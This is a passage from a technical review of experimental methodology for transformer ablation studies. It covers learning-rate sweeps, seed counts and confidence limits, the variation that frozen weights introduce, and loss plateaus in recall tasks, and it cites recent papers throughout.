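$B_j$ writes the input into the state, $C_i$ reads it out, and each $A$ determines how much of the state remains after one step. If every $A$ keeps 99% of the state, about 0.7% of the input's contribution remains after 500 steps, compared with about 61% if every $A$ keeps 99.9%. This small change in the decay changes the signal after 500 steps about ninetyfold, and the gradient that could correct the decay shrinks along with the signal.

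Okpekpe and Orvieto compared two newer models, each with a single layer. Mamba2, which still has a decay factor, was slightly more stable than Mamba. DeltaNet was about as robust as a transformer. DeltaNet updates its state with Householder matrices, which change a vector along only one direction, so distant contributions need not shrink. Okpekpe and Orvieto propose that this explains its stability. But the models also differ in other ways, including state size, so a direct test would change only the decay factor.

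In a simpler recurrent model, the task can limit the usable learning rate. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, studied a state $\kappa$ that starts at zero and changes according to $\dot\kappa=r+\kappa^2$, where training adjusts $r$. The state stays near zero for about $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$, then rises sharply and switches the output. A delay of 10 time units requires $r\approx0.025$, and a delay of 100 requires $r\approx0.00025$. If a training step makes $r$ negative, the state settles at a fixed point and the output never switches. Longer delays therefore need smaller steps, because $r$ is closer to zero. They found that the highest workable rate falls as a power of the delay, and that making more directions of the connection matrix trainable stabilises learning in recurrent networks.

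### Does the lesson apply to frozen transformers?

The decay explanation does not apply to MixiT or Frozen-QK, because neither multiplies a signal by a decay factor at each position. MixiT's typical mixing weight is also the same for near and distant tokens. But an ablation may leave a narrow range of working learning rates for other reasons, and a coarse grid could miss that range. The complete transformer's wide range is weak evidence that the ablated model's range is also wide.

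The learning-rate sweeps for MixiT were much coarser than those for Mamba. Dong and colleagues tried at most three rates per task. For MixiT, they selected the lowest rate on retrieval and k-hop and the highest on addition, modular addition, balanced parentheses and memorisation, so the selected rate was at an edge of the grid on six of nine tasks. Their direct comparison of models on memorisation used a rate of 0.005 throughout, five times the highest rate in the search.

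Lower learning rates are worth trying because recall tasks can need them. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) normally used 0.0001, but added 0.00003 and 0.00001 for tasks with more pairs or a larger vocabulary, which needed lower rates. Repeating training examples also changed the rate the transformers needed. A rate that works on fresh sequences may therefore not suit the fixed set of 40,000 that MixiT trained on.

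*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) froze all the attention weights of a transformer and trained the rest with settings from earlier work on the complete model. On PathFinder, which asks whether a line connects two points in an image, accuracy fell from 67.2% to exactly 50%, or chance, in all five seeds. On image classification, it rose from 50.3% to 53.5%. The PathFinder result could mean that the frozen network lacks capacity or that the settings suited only the complete model.

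*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared frozen layers from a pretrained language model with layers frozen at random values. On a cellular-automaton task, the training loss with random layers stayed at 0.693 for 50,000 steps in both seeds, which is the loss from guessing between two outcomes. The paper concludes that the architecture alone is not enough. But pretrained and random layers can pass on gradients of very different sizes, so the comparison is fair only if each version had a suitable learning rate.

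Some failures persist when the learning rate changes. *Latest Exact Match Attention* tested long-range recall in Gated DeltaNet, a relative of DeltaNet, and found no improvement at 0.0003 or 0.003 over the original rate of 0.001. This makes a badly chosen rate a less likely cause, although a rate that works could still lie between or outside the tested values.

### A grid that misses every working rate

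Suppose an ablated network learns recall only at rates between 0.0002 and 0.00063. This window is half a decade wide, so its upper end is about 3.2 times its lower end. An experimenter who tries 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 will see three failures. Running ten seeds at each rate will produce thirty failures, all caused by the same gap in the grid.

If the window's position is unrelated to the grid, and we ignore the ends of the grid, the chance of missing it is

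$$1-\frac{v}{s},$$

where $v$ is the width of the window in decades and $s$ is the spacing between rates. The chance is zero if $s$ is no larger than $v$. Points one decade apart miss a half-decade window half the time. Four evenly spaced rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, the range used in Zoology, are two-thirds of a decade apart and would miss it a quarter of the time. Doubling the rate at each point ensures that the grid hits any window at least a factor of two wide within its range.

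Experimenters can also draw learning rates at random. Mai and colleagues drew 20 combinations of learning rate and dropout when they compared HyperMixer, which has no attention, with a transformer. If a half-decade window lies within a three-decade range, each draw has a one-in-six chance of hitting it. The probability that every draw misses is 48% with four draws and 2.6% with 20.

Researchers often start with a coarse grid of learning rates and refine it around the best result. This doesn't work if accuracy is at the floor for every learning rate, because there is no best result to refine around. Training loss is more informative, since it can start to fall before accuracy rises.

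### Optimiser, batch size, weight decay and warm-up

Changing the optimiser requires a new grid of learning rates. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) found that rates of about 0.1 to 1 worked with SGD but made training diverge with Adam. In the same study, a model that attends only to the highest-scoring tokens learned faster than one with full attention at lower rates, but its advantage shrank at higher ones.

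The choice of optimiser can also change the measured effect of an ablation. In the 5-billion-token runs of Ndubuaku and colleagues, the attention-only model's loss was 0.068 higher than the standard model's with AdamW but only 0.029 higher with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Both comparisons used the best learning rate for each model and optimiser. After 30 billion tokens, switching optimiser changed either model's loss by no more than about 0.002.

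Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, found a similar early advantage for Muon when a single weight matrix of width $d$ had to store facts. If the $i$th most common fact occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha>1$, one step with a large batch stores about

$$d^{\,1+\frac{1}{2\alpha}}\ \text{facts with Muon},\qquad d^{\,\frac{1}{2\alpha}}\ \text{with SGD},$$

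ignoring logarithmic factors. With small batches the two do equally well, because a step cannot store facts missing from its batch. A simplified analysis of later steps found that both approach the matrix's limit of about $d^2$ facts. The early difference in what they store therefore doesn't come from the matrix's capacity.

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In AdamW, it multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength, so its effect depends on the learning rate. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) therefore varied the learning rate and decay strength together, testing four values of each. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), removing weight decay made almost no difference.

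AdamW's weight decay may still shrink a frozen matrix if the code sets the matrix's gradient to zero but leaves it in the optimiser. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, the matrix would fall to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps. In a Frozen-QK experiment, this would make attention steadily more even. Comparing the frozen matrices before and after training will show whether this happened.

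Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training so that large early steps do not push the network into a region from which it cannot recover. Okpekpe and Orvieto warmed up over the first 10% of training. The schedule can also matter later. *Latest Exact Match Attention* gradually turned soft attention into attention to a single token. This was unstable for some seeds while the rate decayed from its normal peak of 0.0003, so the experimenters lowered the rate to 0.00005 for this phase.

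### Keeping the best rate stable across widths

Sweeping the learning rate fully at every width takes a lot of compute, so researchers often tune it on a small network and reuse the value for a larger one. Greg Yang and co-authors developed maximal-update parametrisation to make this possible. It scales each layer's initial weights, learning rate and outputs with width so that the best overall rate stays about the same.

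One of its rules comes from counting terms. Each output of a hidden layer of width $n$ is a sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i.$$

Adam changes each $w_i$ by about $\eta$, and these changes tend to push the output in the same direction. The output therefore changes in proportion to $\eta n$, so this layer's learning rate must scale as $1/n$. A token's embedding involves no such sum, so its rate can stay the same. Training aligns matching queries and keys, so their dot product can grow in proportion to the query dimension $d$. The method therefore divides attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

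An ablation can invalidate these rules. In Frozen-QK, training can align queries and keys only by changing the vectors that enter the frozen matrices. If this alignment is weak, dividing by $d$ makes attention too even. In MixiT, the typical weight on another position is $1/\sqrt{nN}$, where $n$ is the width and $N$ is the number of positions. Making the network four times as wide therefore halves this weight, and the standard rules do not compensate for the change. An ablated model needs its own derivation of how each layer's signals and updates change with width.

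Checking whether a learning rate transfers between models can take only a few runs. Ndubuaku and colleagues reused their base rates for models of other sizes, then tested half and double the rate at the smallest and largest sizes. At the largest size, the reused rate gave a loss of 2.066, compared with 2.074 and 2.078 for the alternatives. At the smallest size, all three losses were between 2.851 and 2.857.

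### When to stop searching

A learning-rate sweep is wide enough when performance gets worse on both sides of the best rate. If the best rate is at the edge of the grid, the experimenter should extend the grid in that direction until performance drops. The complete and ablated models each need their own sweep under this rule, even if they end up with different rates.

If every learning rate fails, there is no best rate to bracket. The sweep should then run from rates so low that the training loss barely moves to rates so high that it diverges, with each rate at most double the one before. If any rate brings the loss below the level for guessing, the experimenter should search more finely around that rate. If none does, the experimenter can make the task easier, for example by using two pairs instead of 30. Once the ablated network learns the easier version, the experimenter can add pairs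 gradually and track how the range of working rates changes.

A full learning-rate sweep can rule out a badly chosen rate, but training may still have failed for another reason. Coser and colleagues trained unablated transformers to reconstruct hidden parts of their inputs before training them on the labels. On PathFinder, this raised accuracy from 67% to 85% with the same architecture and dataset. They also varied the learning rate in a small synthetic task, where the extra training step improved accuracy by about 10% at the best rates.

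They prove for a simplified model that training on the labels alone may give no initial signal for learning a useful attention pattern. The network averages its outputs over all positions before it predicts the label. At first, every position attends equally to every other. A small change in the attention scores may redistribute attention at each position while the total attention that each token receives stays the same. The average does not change, so the gradient in that direction is zero. A higher learning rate cannot help because it only multiplies that zero. Training the model to reconstruct hidden inputs can provide a nonzero gradient.

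## How many random seeds must fail before the failure counts?

Two training runs of the same network can end very differently, even at a good learning rate. The random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training data. On recall tasks, changing the seed is often enough to change whether a run learns the task or stays at chance. A few failed seeds are therefore weak evidence that an ablated transformer lacks capacity.

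### Why scores form two clusters

Suppose an experimenter trains a network on the retrieval task with ten seeds. Seven runs reach 100% and three stay at the floor of about 13%. The mean is 74%, but no run scores near that. Statisticians call results with two clusters like these bimodal.

Recall tends to produce this pattern because the two halves of an induction head are useful only together. The first head's record of the preceding key doesn't improve any prediction until the second head reads it, and the second head has nothing to read until the first has written that record. The loss therefore stays flat until both heads begin to form, then falls quickly, so few runs end halfway. In Pythia, a family of small language models, Baherwani and colleagues found that some seeds never learned a simple repetition task, while others learned it at random times.

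A low mean can include successful runs. Dong and colleagues report 48.58% for MixiT on k-hop. If that were an average over seeds, about a fifth of the runs could have solved the task while the rest stayed at a floor of 34%.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues used enough seeds to see the clusters clearly. For each model size, they trained 200 transformers to add numbers and 250 to count from one number to another, then tested them on longer problems than any in training. At many sizes, one group of runs did well and another failed. All the runs had learned the training distribution, so these were failures to generalise, but the same statistics apply to failures to learn.

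Scoring only completely correct answers can exaggerate such a split, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes smoothly, and still found two clusters.

They found the same pattern in a pretrained language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output matrix to random values, then continued training 80 copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near 0% because they didn't give valid answers, while others scored at least 25%, the rate for guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above 25%. The overall training losses formed only one cluster, so the split couldn't be detected from them.

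### Model size and the solve rate

In the addition experiment, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually with network size, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. Someone who trained only one network at each size could easily mistake the jump for a sharp limit on capacity.

On the counting task, widening the network first lowered the mean accuracy and later raised it. The mean among successful runs rose throughout, so the early drop came from a lower solve rate. An ablation could likewise lower the mean by making success rarer, without making successful runs any worse.

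### What zero successes can rule out

Let $p$ again be the probability that one run solves the task, or the solve rate. If the $n$ runs are independent, the probability that all of them fail is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A network that solves the task in 30% of runs will fail three times in a row 34% of the time. To find the highest solve rate that $n$ failures leave plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

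$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

When every seed fails, the upper limit on the true solve rate, at 95% confidence, is the rate above which all the seeds would fail less than 5% of the time.

| Seeds, all failed | Highest solve rate still allowed | Chance of this result if the solve rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 16 | 17% | 3% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.0002% |

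If all $n$ seeds fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the solve rate is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ above about ten. Ablation studies commonly use three seeds, but three failures don't rule out a solve rate above 50%. Ruling out a solve rate of 5% takes 59 failed seeds.

No number of failed runs can bring the upper limit on the solve rate down to zero. Zhao and colleagues take the size at which successful runs first appear as the minimum capacity for the task. But 200 failures still allow a solve rate of up to 1.5%, so that size may only be where success becomes common enough to observe. All their one-layer counting networks also failed on longer sequences, at every width. At any one width, 250 failures still allow a solve rate of up to 1.2%.

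As calculated earlier, failures multiply the odds that the network lacks capacity by $1/f$, where $f$ is the chance that a network with the capacity would fail every run. If every solve rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand, then

$$f=\int_0^1(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If a network with the capacity to learn the task is equally likely to have any solve rate from 0 to 100%, three failed seeds raise the odds that capacity is missing fourfold, and 59 raise them sixtyfold. But an ablated network may well have the capacity and still solve the task on very few seeds. If its solve rate is 1%, 59 failures raise the odds only 1.8-fold.

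A hyperparameter search can provide many more runs than the final comparison. The grid that Dong and colleagues list for retrieval contains 216 combinations of depth, width, number of heads, learning rate and batch size. Suppose they trained MixiT once with each combination, using a different random seed each time, and no run solved the task. Its average solve rate over the grid would be at most 1.4%, at 95% confidence. Bad luck would then be an unlikely explanation, but the failure could still have a cause that all the runs shared, such as the set of 40,000 training sequences or the lack of learning rates below 0.0001.

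### Twenty-four recipes for a complete transformer

A complete transformer can fail in the way researchers expect of one without working attention. *State Space Attention* (Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) introduces a form of attention that keeps only a limited amount of past text, and compares it with ordinary transformers trained for the purpose. In the paper's retrieval task, statements such as "VAR abc = 41" are hidden in children's stories. At the end, the network is given the key "abc" and has to return 41. The text is 1,024 characters long, and the transformer can attend to all of it.

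The experiment covered four versions of the task, with between 8 and 24 statements, and three seeds for each version, for twelve cases in total. A case counted as solved if the network answered at least 99% of the validation examples correctly. Of the 24 training recipes tried, the best solved six of the twelve cases, and none solved all three seeds of any version.

Failed networks often produced a plausible value that did not depend on the key. Çakar and Pehlevan asked one of them 64 questions about eight passages. For each passage, it gave the same answer to every question and was right once, for a total of eight correct answers. A successful network answered all 64 correctly.

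Çakar and Pehlevan had removed nothing from these networks, which learned to predict the next character of ordinary stories before the retrieval phase. When they extended this first phase from 73 million to 998 million characters and left the retrieval phase unchanged, one training recipe succeeded in all twelve cases instead of six, with the same architecture. Capacity was therefore not the cause of the earlier failures. If the networks had been ablated, many readers would have concluded from those failures that the missing part performs the lookup.

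More story training may have helped by forming attention heads that the retrieval task could reuse, but it also gave the networks many more training steps, so this comparison doesn't show why it helped. When the story phase was short, adding an output trained to point to the relevant statement also led to success in all twelve cases.

### Comparing two solve rates

Experimenters can use Fisher's exact test to check whether an ablation lowered the solve rate, which is a different question from whether any solution exists. Suppose the complete model solves the task with all three of its seeds and the ablated model with none of its three. If the ablation had no effect, the three successes were equally likely to be any three of the six runs. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, so the chance that all three belong to the complete model is one in 20.

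| Complete model | Ablated model | Chance of a gap this large if the ablation has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8% |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.6% |

These chances double if a gap in the other direction would also have counted. With three seeds per model, even the most extreme result is only borderline evidence of any difference. An experimenter needs about 20 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the solve rate from 90% to 50%.

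After longer story training, the number of solved cases rose from six to twelve. Luck alone would produce an increase at least this large 0.7% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, although the test doesn't account for the cases coming from four versions of the task. Another recipe, which used standard attention and no longer asked two questions about each passage, solved 10 of 12 cases after the same long story phase. The difference between 10 and 12 could easily be luck, which would produce a gap at least this large 24% of the time.

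Çakar and Pehlevan also removed parts of the training procedure for a 400-million-parameter version of their own model. One part, called recovery, tests whether keeping a discarded piece of text would have corrected an error. One of three runs with the full procedure learned to match the key, and neither of the two runs without recovery did. They write that recovery seems essential, but if removing it had no effect and the solve rate was one in three, both runs would still fail 44% of the time. Runs that kept recovery but changed something else mostly succeeded, which slightly supports their claim. They acknowledge that two or three runs are too few to rank the variants.

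### Where the randomness comes from

One seed usually controls several sources of randomness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated two of them by training a 300-million-parameter language model five times in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two effects added up like independent errors, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs are few for estimating a spread, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar overlap for image generators. Holding one source fixed therefore removes less variation than it would if the effects were independent.

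*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that both sources also affected how models behaved on unfamiliar inputs, by about the same amount, although neither affected accuracy on inputs like the training data.

A run may succeed only because its initial weights happened to be paired with a particular data order. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on made-up statements about the positions of cities. They then trained each one to compute angles between cities and tested it on new combinations. The pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7% to 50%. They also took ten runs and tried every pairing of their initial weights and data orders. A run's original score didn't predict how well its weights would do with other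 data orders or how well its data order would do with other weights.

Good results were also rare, with only three of the 278 networks reaching 40%. At that rate, an experimenter who tried 59 seeds would find no such network more than half the time.

Yang and Park also repeated only the second training phase, using 14 data orders for each of seven pretrained networks. For most of the networks, results varied much less across data orders than across pretraining seeds. If every ablation run starts from the same pretrained model, consistent failures may therefore come from that model.

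Even runs with the same seed can differ, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. Çakar and Pehlevan trained one 400-million-parameter model three times with the same settings and seed. One run reached 89.7%, and the other two reached 29.7% and 28.8%.

Changing the seed can vary less of the training run than intended. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports that its seed changed the initial weights but not the order of the data, so all three runs saw identical batches. If an ablated model fails three times under these conditions, an unlucky data order could have caused all three failures.

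An ablation can also accidentally change the random numbers used in training. If the complete model draws initial weights for a part the ablated model lacks, every number drawn afterwards differs, including those that shuffle the data. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) avoids this by drawing the added part's weights from a separate random stream. Both models then train on the same data, and the experimenter can compare them seed by seed.

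### Why frozen weights need a new draw for each run

Training can correct an unlucky initial value in a trainable matrix, but not in a frozen one. In the recall construction for MixiT, for example, two nearly equal mixing coefficients would make two positions hard to tell apart, and training could not change the coefficients. Runs that share one frozen draw therefore test only that draw.

Suppose half of all sets of mixing matrices allow the network to solve the task in 80% of runs, and the other half never do. An experimenter who draws one set and trains ten times will see ten failures about half the time. If each run uses a new set, the solve rate per run is 40%, and the chance of ten failures is 0.6%.

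A single random draw can mislead even without further training. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) switched off randomly chosen attention heads in a trained language model as a control. One random choice gave 36.05% on an induction test, while eight others averaged 8%. In another model, the first choice was typical, but one draw alone could not have shown that. The paper recommends at least five seeds when such a control has a large or unexpected effect.

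Zhong and Andreas redrew the frozen inner weights of their random transformer for each of their ten restarts. If all ten solved retrieval, the solve rate over random draws is at least 74% at 95% confidence, so the capacity for the task doesn't depend on a rare draw. Dong and colleagues don't say whether they redrew MixiT's matrices between runs. Adding heads supplies more random matrices, but at a fixed width it also makes each head narrower, so it can't replace redrawing them.

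An experimenter can distinguish a bad draw of the frozen values from a bad training run by training several times with each of several draws. With ten draws and three training seeds each, it would suggest that the frozen values matter if all the successes came from the same two draws. Successes spread evenly across the draws would point to the initial trainable weights or the data order. If all 30 runs fail, they still cover only ten draws, so up to 26% of draws might have produced a success within three attempts.

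### How to report the runs

Before training, the experimenter should decide which accuracy counts as solving the task and how many runs to do. The report should give the score of every run, including any that diverged, preferably plotted as a row of points. If the runs used different learning rates or frozen draws, the report should also list which ones each run used.

The solve rate should come with the number of successful runs, the total number of runs and a confidence interval. Six successes in twelve runs give a 95% interval from 21% to 79%, and twelve in twelve give an interval from 74% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues report the share of successful runs separately from the mean accuracy among them, so readers can see whether a change made success rarer or lowered the accuracy of the successful networks.

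To judge capacity, the experimenter needs only the best run. A success under any recipe counts, so the experimenter can change the recipe between runs and stop at the first success. At a solve rate of 5%, the first success takes 20 runs on average. Changing the recipe also protects against a flaw in a single recipe that would make every seed fail.

The best of many scores is partly luck, so the experimenter should retest the top-scoring network on fresh sequences. With 4,000 test sequences and a floor of 13.3%, the best of 59 networks that only guess will score about 14.5%. A network that solves the task will score high again. If the experimenter saves its weights, anyone can check the existence proof without repeating the search.

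## Was the model trained for long enough?

A transformer can stay at the same loss for thousands of steps and then learn the task within a few hundred. Researchers call the flat stretch a loss plateau and the sudden drop abrupt learning. Until the drop, the loss curve looks like that of a network that can never learn the task, so an experimenter who stops the run on the plateau cannot tell whether more training would have helped.

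In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) produced the pattern in a one-layer transformer with a single head. The network is trained to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Every training step uses 256 fresh sequences, so the network cannot overfit. It soon copies the first number correctly, but its loss hardly changes between steps 50 and 150, then falls sharply.

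The loss can drop abruptly without any change in the training procedure. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) reports such a drop in a BERT model trained with fixed settings to fill in missing entries of a matrix. Before the drop, the model only copied the masked input.

### Why attention learns late

One cause of plateaus is that attention receives little useful gradient until the output layer carries some information. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied this in a network that decides whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol. The alphabet has $d$ symbols. If symbol $i$ receives a total share $\gamma_i$ of the attention and has output weight $\beta_i$, the prediction is

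$$f=\sum_i\gamma_i\beta_i-1.$$

Let $\alpha_i$ be the attention score of symbol $i$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha_i}=\gamma_i\Bigl(\beta_i-\sum_j\gamma_j\beta_j\Bigr).$$

If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero for every symbol, and shifting attention changes nothing. Training can start to change the attention scores only once the output weights differ.

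Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that whether a model learns can depend on which layer is trained first. The model will learn any target symbol if the output layer gets one gradient step, then the attention scores get one, and then the output layer is trained further. If the attention step comes first, starting from uniform attention, then for at least one target symbol, no output weights can give a low loss. In experiments with 50 symbols, test accuracy reached 100% when the output layer was trained first and 76% when attention was. Training both together also reached 100%, but attention hardly changed for the first 30 steps. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that this lag may help explain abrupt learning, although their proof covers only layers trained in turn.

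The same task also provides a case of missing capacity. If the attention scores are frozen, a single head cannot do the task for every target symbol, whatever the output weights. Several heads cannot do it either if there are fewer than a constant times $\sqrt d$ of them and the output weights are not too large, but $d$ suitably set heads are enough. The proof does not directly apply to Frozen-QK, because its trainable embeddings can change the attention scores.

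*The emergence of sparse attention* estimates how long the lag lasts. In its simplified model, only one of $T$ tokens matters, always at the same position, and each token is a vector with $d$ entries. Let $w$ measure how far the output weights have aligned with the correct ones, $a$ the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the others, and $\alpha$ that token's share of the attention. While $\alpha$ is small, the paper's equations for their rates of change reduce to

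$$\dot w=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d},\qquad \dot a=\frac{\alpha w}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha=\frac{e^a}{T}.$$

At first $w=0$, so the attention score does not move, and $w$ itself grows slowly because $\alpha$ is only $1/T$. Later each speeds up the other. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $a=w^2/2$, so the plateau lasts about

$$T\sqrt d\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw\approx1.25\,T\sqrt d,$$

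in units of training time. The paper's simulations show almost the same dependence on $T$ and $d$. For 512 tokens with 64 entries each, the equations imply that after 90% of the plateau the relevant token still receives less than 1% of the attention, and the loss has fallen by only 0.3%.

Associative recall needs two attention layers to learn together, and its plateau grows faster. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $k$ pairs, the same paper measured a plateau of about

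$$0.55\,V^{0.79}\,k^{2.25}$$

steps. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the plateau nearly five times as long. The measurement has a weakness, because the paper counts the plateau as over once accuracy reaches 5%. With fewer than 20 pairs, a network can score 5% by guessing among the values present.

The formula's absolute step counts depend on the training recipe. It gives about 93,000 steps for 256 tokens and 30 pairs, but Zhong and Andreas's random transformers learned retrieval within 10,000 steps. The shorter sequences in their training data may have made the lookup easier to learn.

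### Softmax and tasks with a hidden first step

Plateaus are also common when a task has an intermediate step that the training labels do not reveal. In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) built images from two digits and two items of clothing. The network must classify the top-right item if the digits match and the bottom-left item if they don't. It receives only the final label, so it has to learn to compare the digits without labels for that step. Choosing an item at random and classifying it correctly gives an accuracy of about 50%. Complete vision transformers stayed near this level for many passes through the training set (epochs), and then some jumped to about 90%.

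In a network that never made the jump, simple classifiers could read both digits from the internal vectors but not which item to classify, so the network had the information but did not combine it. Its attention to the digits was small and nearly uniform, and the softmax passes little gradient to the scores of tokens that get little attention. If a token has attention weight $a$, the derivative of that weight with respect to its score is $a(1-a)$, or about 0.01 when $a=0.01$. The gradients of the query and key matrices were roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than those of the value matrix.

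The most effective fix, NormSoftmax, divides the attention scores by their standard deviation whenever that is smaller than the usual divisor. This enlarges small differences between scores. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried a fixed divisor of 1/3 instead of the usual 8. The table shows how many runs learned the comparison.

| Attention | Fixed layout | Fixed layout, several learning-rate schedules | Digits and clothes can swap places |
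|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 7 of 10 | 4 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Divisor of 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 36 | 1 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 36 of 36 | 3 of 4 |

In the first column, successful runs with the standard softmax took 207 epochs on average, and those with NormSoftmax took 28.

The smaller divisor, like the rescaled attention scores in the translation experiment, adds no capacity. A simpler test was to train the standard network for longer. After 3,000 epochs, the network had learned the comparison with all four seeds under every learning-rate schedule tested, so the earlier failed runs had been stopped too soon.

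Softmax cannot be the only cause of plateaus, since Gopalani and Hu's small transformer plateaued without it. *The emergence of sparse attention* also notes that networks without attention can learn abruptly when several layers depend on each other. MixiT cannot get stuck learning an attention pattern, but its MLPs may still have to learn several dependent steps before any of them improves the prediction.

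### The search for a sparse attention pattern

Baherwani and colleagues studied what makes an attention pattern hard to find. In the linear-map task from their comparison with MLP-Mixer, each output bit is the parity of a fixed set of input bits. A one-layer transformer learned these sets one at a time, in an order that varied between seeds. At one point, for example, the loss fell suddenly as two heads concentrated their attention on the right bits for a single output.

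The researchers then varied the number of input bits and how many of them mattered, training for 10,000 steps with three seeds. The last column gives the number of possible sets when half the bits matter.

| Input bits | What the transformer learned | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | every version | 70 |
| 16 | most versions, with more difficulty when about half the bits mattered | 12,870 |
| 32 | almost only the versions with one relevant bit or all 32 | 601,080,390 |

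The number of candidates helps explain why medium sparsity is hardest, since there is only one way to choose all the bits. But it doesn't explain why the transformer learned the task with three bits chosen from 16, which has 560 candidates, and apparently didn't learn the one with two bits chosen from 32, which has 496.

Adding layers made training harder. Transformers with 8 and 12 layers failed to learn a linear map in 10,000 steps, although one layer was enough. The deeper networks had the capacity because, as in image recognition, they could copy the shallower network and use the extra layers to pass its output through unchanged. Adding heads helped, possibly because each head searches for a solution separately. Even a model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned the linear map quickly.

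On cellular automata with 256 possible rules, the plateau lasted longer when rows were longer, although each new cell still depended on only three neighbouring cells. With rows of 512 cells, a four-layer transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps. Each batch held a fixed number of tokens, so batches of longer rows contained fewer examples, which may explain part of the delay. Changing the number of rules or colours usually had little effect on the plateau.

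### Abilities that appear at random times in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps in the Pythia language models. They examined ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using checkpoints saved over 143,000 training steps. In the main test, the prompt is a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model has to predict that token. They counted the ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

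The seeds that never learned the task were all at the smaller sizes. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it. The times at which they did so varied widely, but were earlier on average in larger models. The results were similar for repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying who receives something in a sentence. If some seeds of a given size succeeded, size alone cannot explain why the others failed.

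The probability of the right token stayed near zero and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the earlier checkpoint with the attention patterns of selected heads replaced by those from the later one, keeping everything else the same. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the ability. In the copying test, these heads included one that looked at the previous token and another that found the token to copy, which matches the two halves of an induction head.

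The rest of the network was therefore almost ready before the jump. However, the checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart, so the transplant does not show how ready the rest of the network was earlier on the plateau. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure recovery. Different prompts for the same task could become solvable at different times.

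### Supplying the attention pattern

If finding the attention pattern causes the delay, supplying it should end the plateau. Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 made the network learn faster, while factors of 0.2 and 0.5 prolonged the plateau. They also took the embeddings, queries and keys from a finished run, froze them, and retrained the rest from random values. This removed the plateau, but doing the same with a finished MLP did not.

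Baherwani and colleagues instead added a bias to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+c\,A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if position $i$ should attend to position $j$ and 0 otherwise. This is the change that, as mentioned earlier, made the linear map with eight relevant bits out of 16 quick to learn. On cellular automata, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length, including the 512 cells on which the unaided network had made no progress.

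If the network learns quickly once the intervention gives it the attention pattern, then its value matrices, MLPs and output layer are sufficient for the rest of the task, and the obstacle was finding the pattern. This does not prove that the original network had the capacity, because its own queries and keys might be unable to produce the pattern. For the 16-bit linear map, they can produce it, at least if the positions have trainable vectors, because the pattern is a 16×16 table of scores and a head of dimension 16, as in these experiments, can produce any such table.

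A more general test is to reduce $c$ gradually to zero while training continues. If the network still solves the task without the bias, its final weights prove that the original architecture can solve it. If accuracy collapses, the queries and keys may be unable to produce the pattern, or training may have failed to find weights that produce it.

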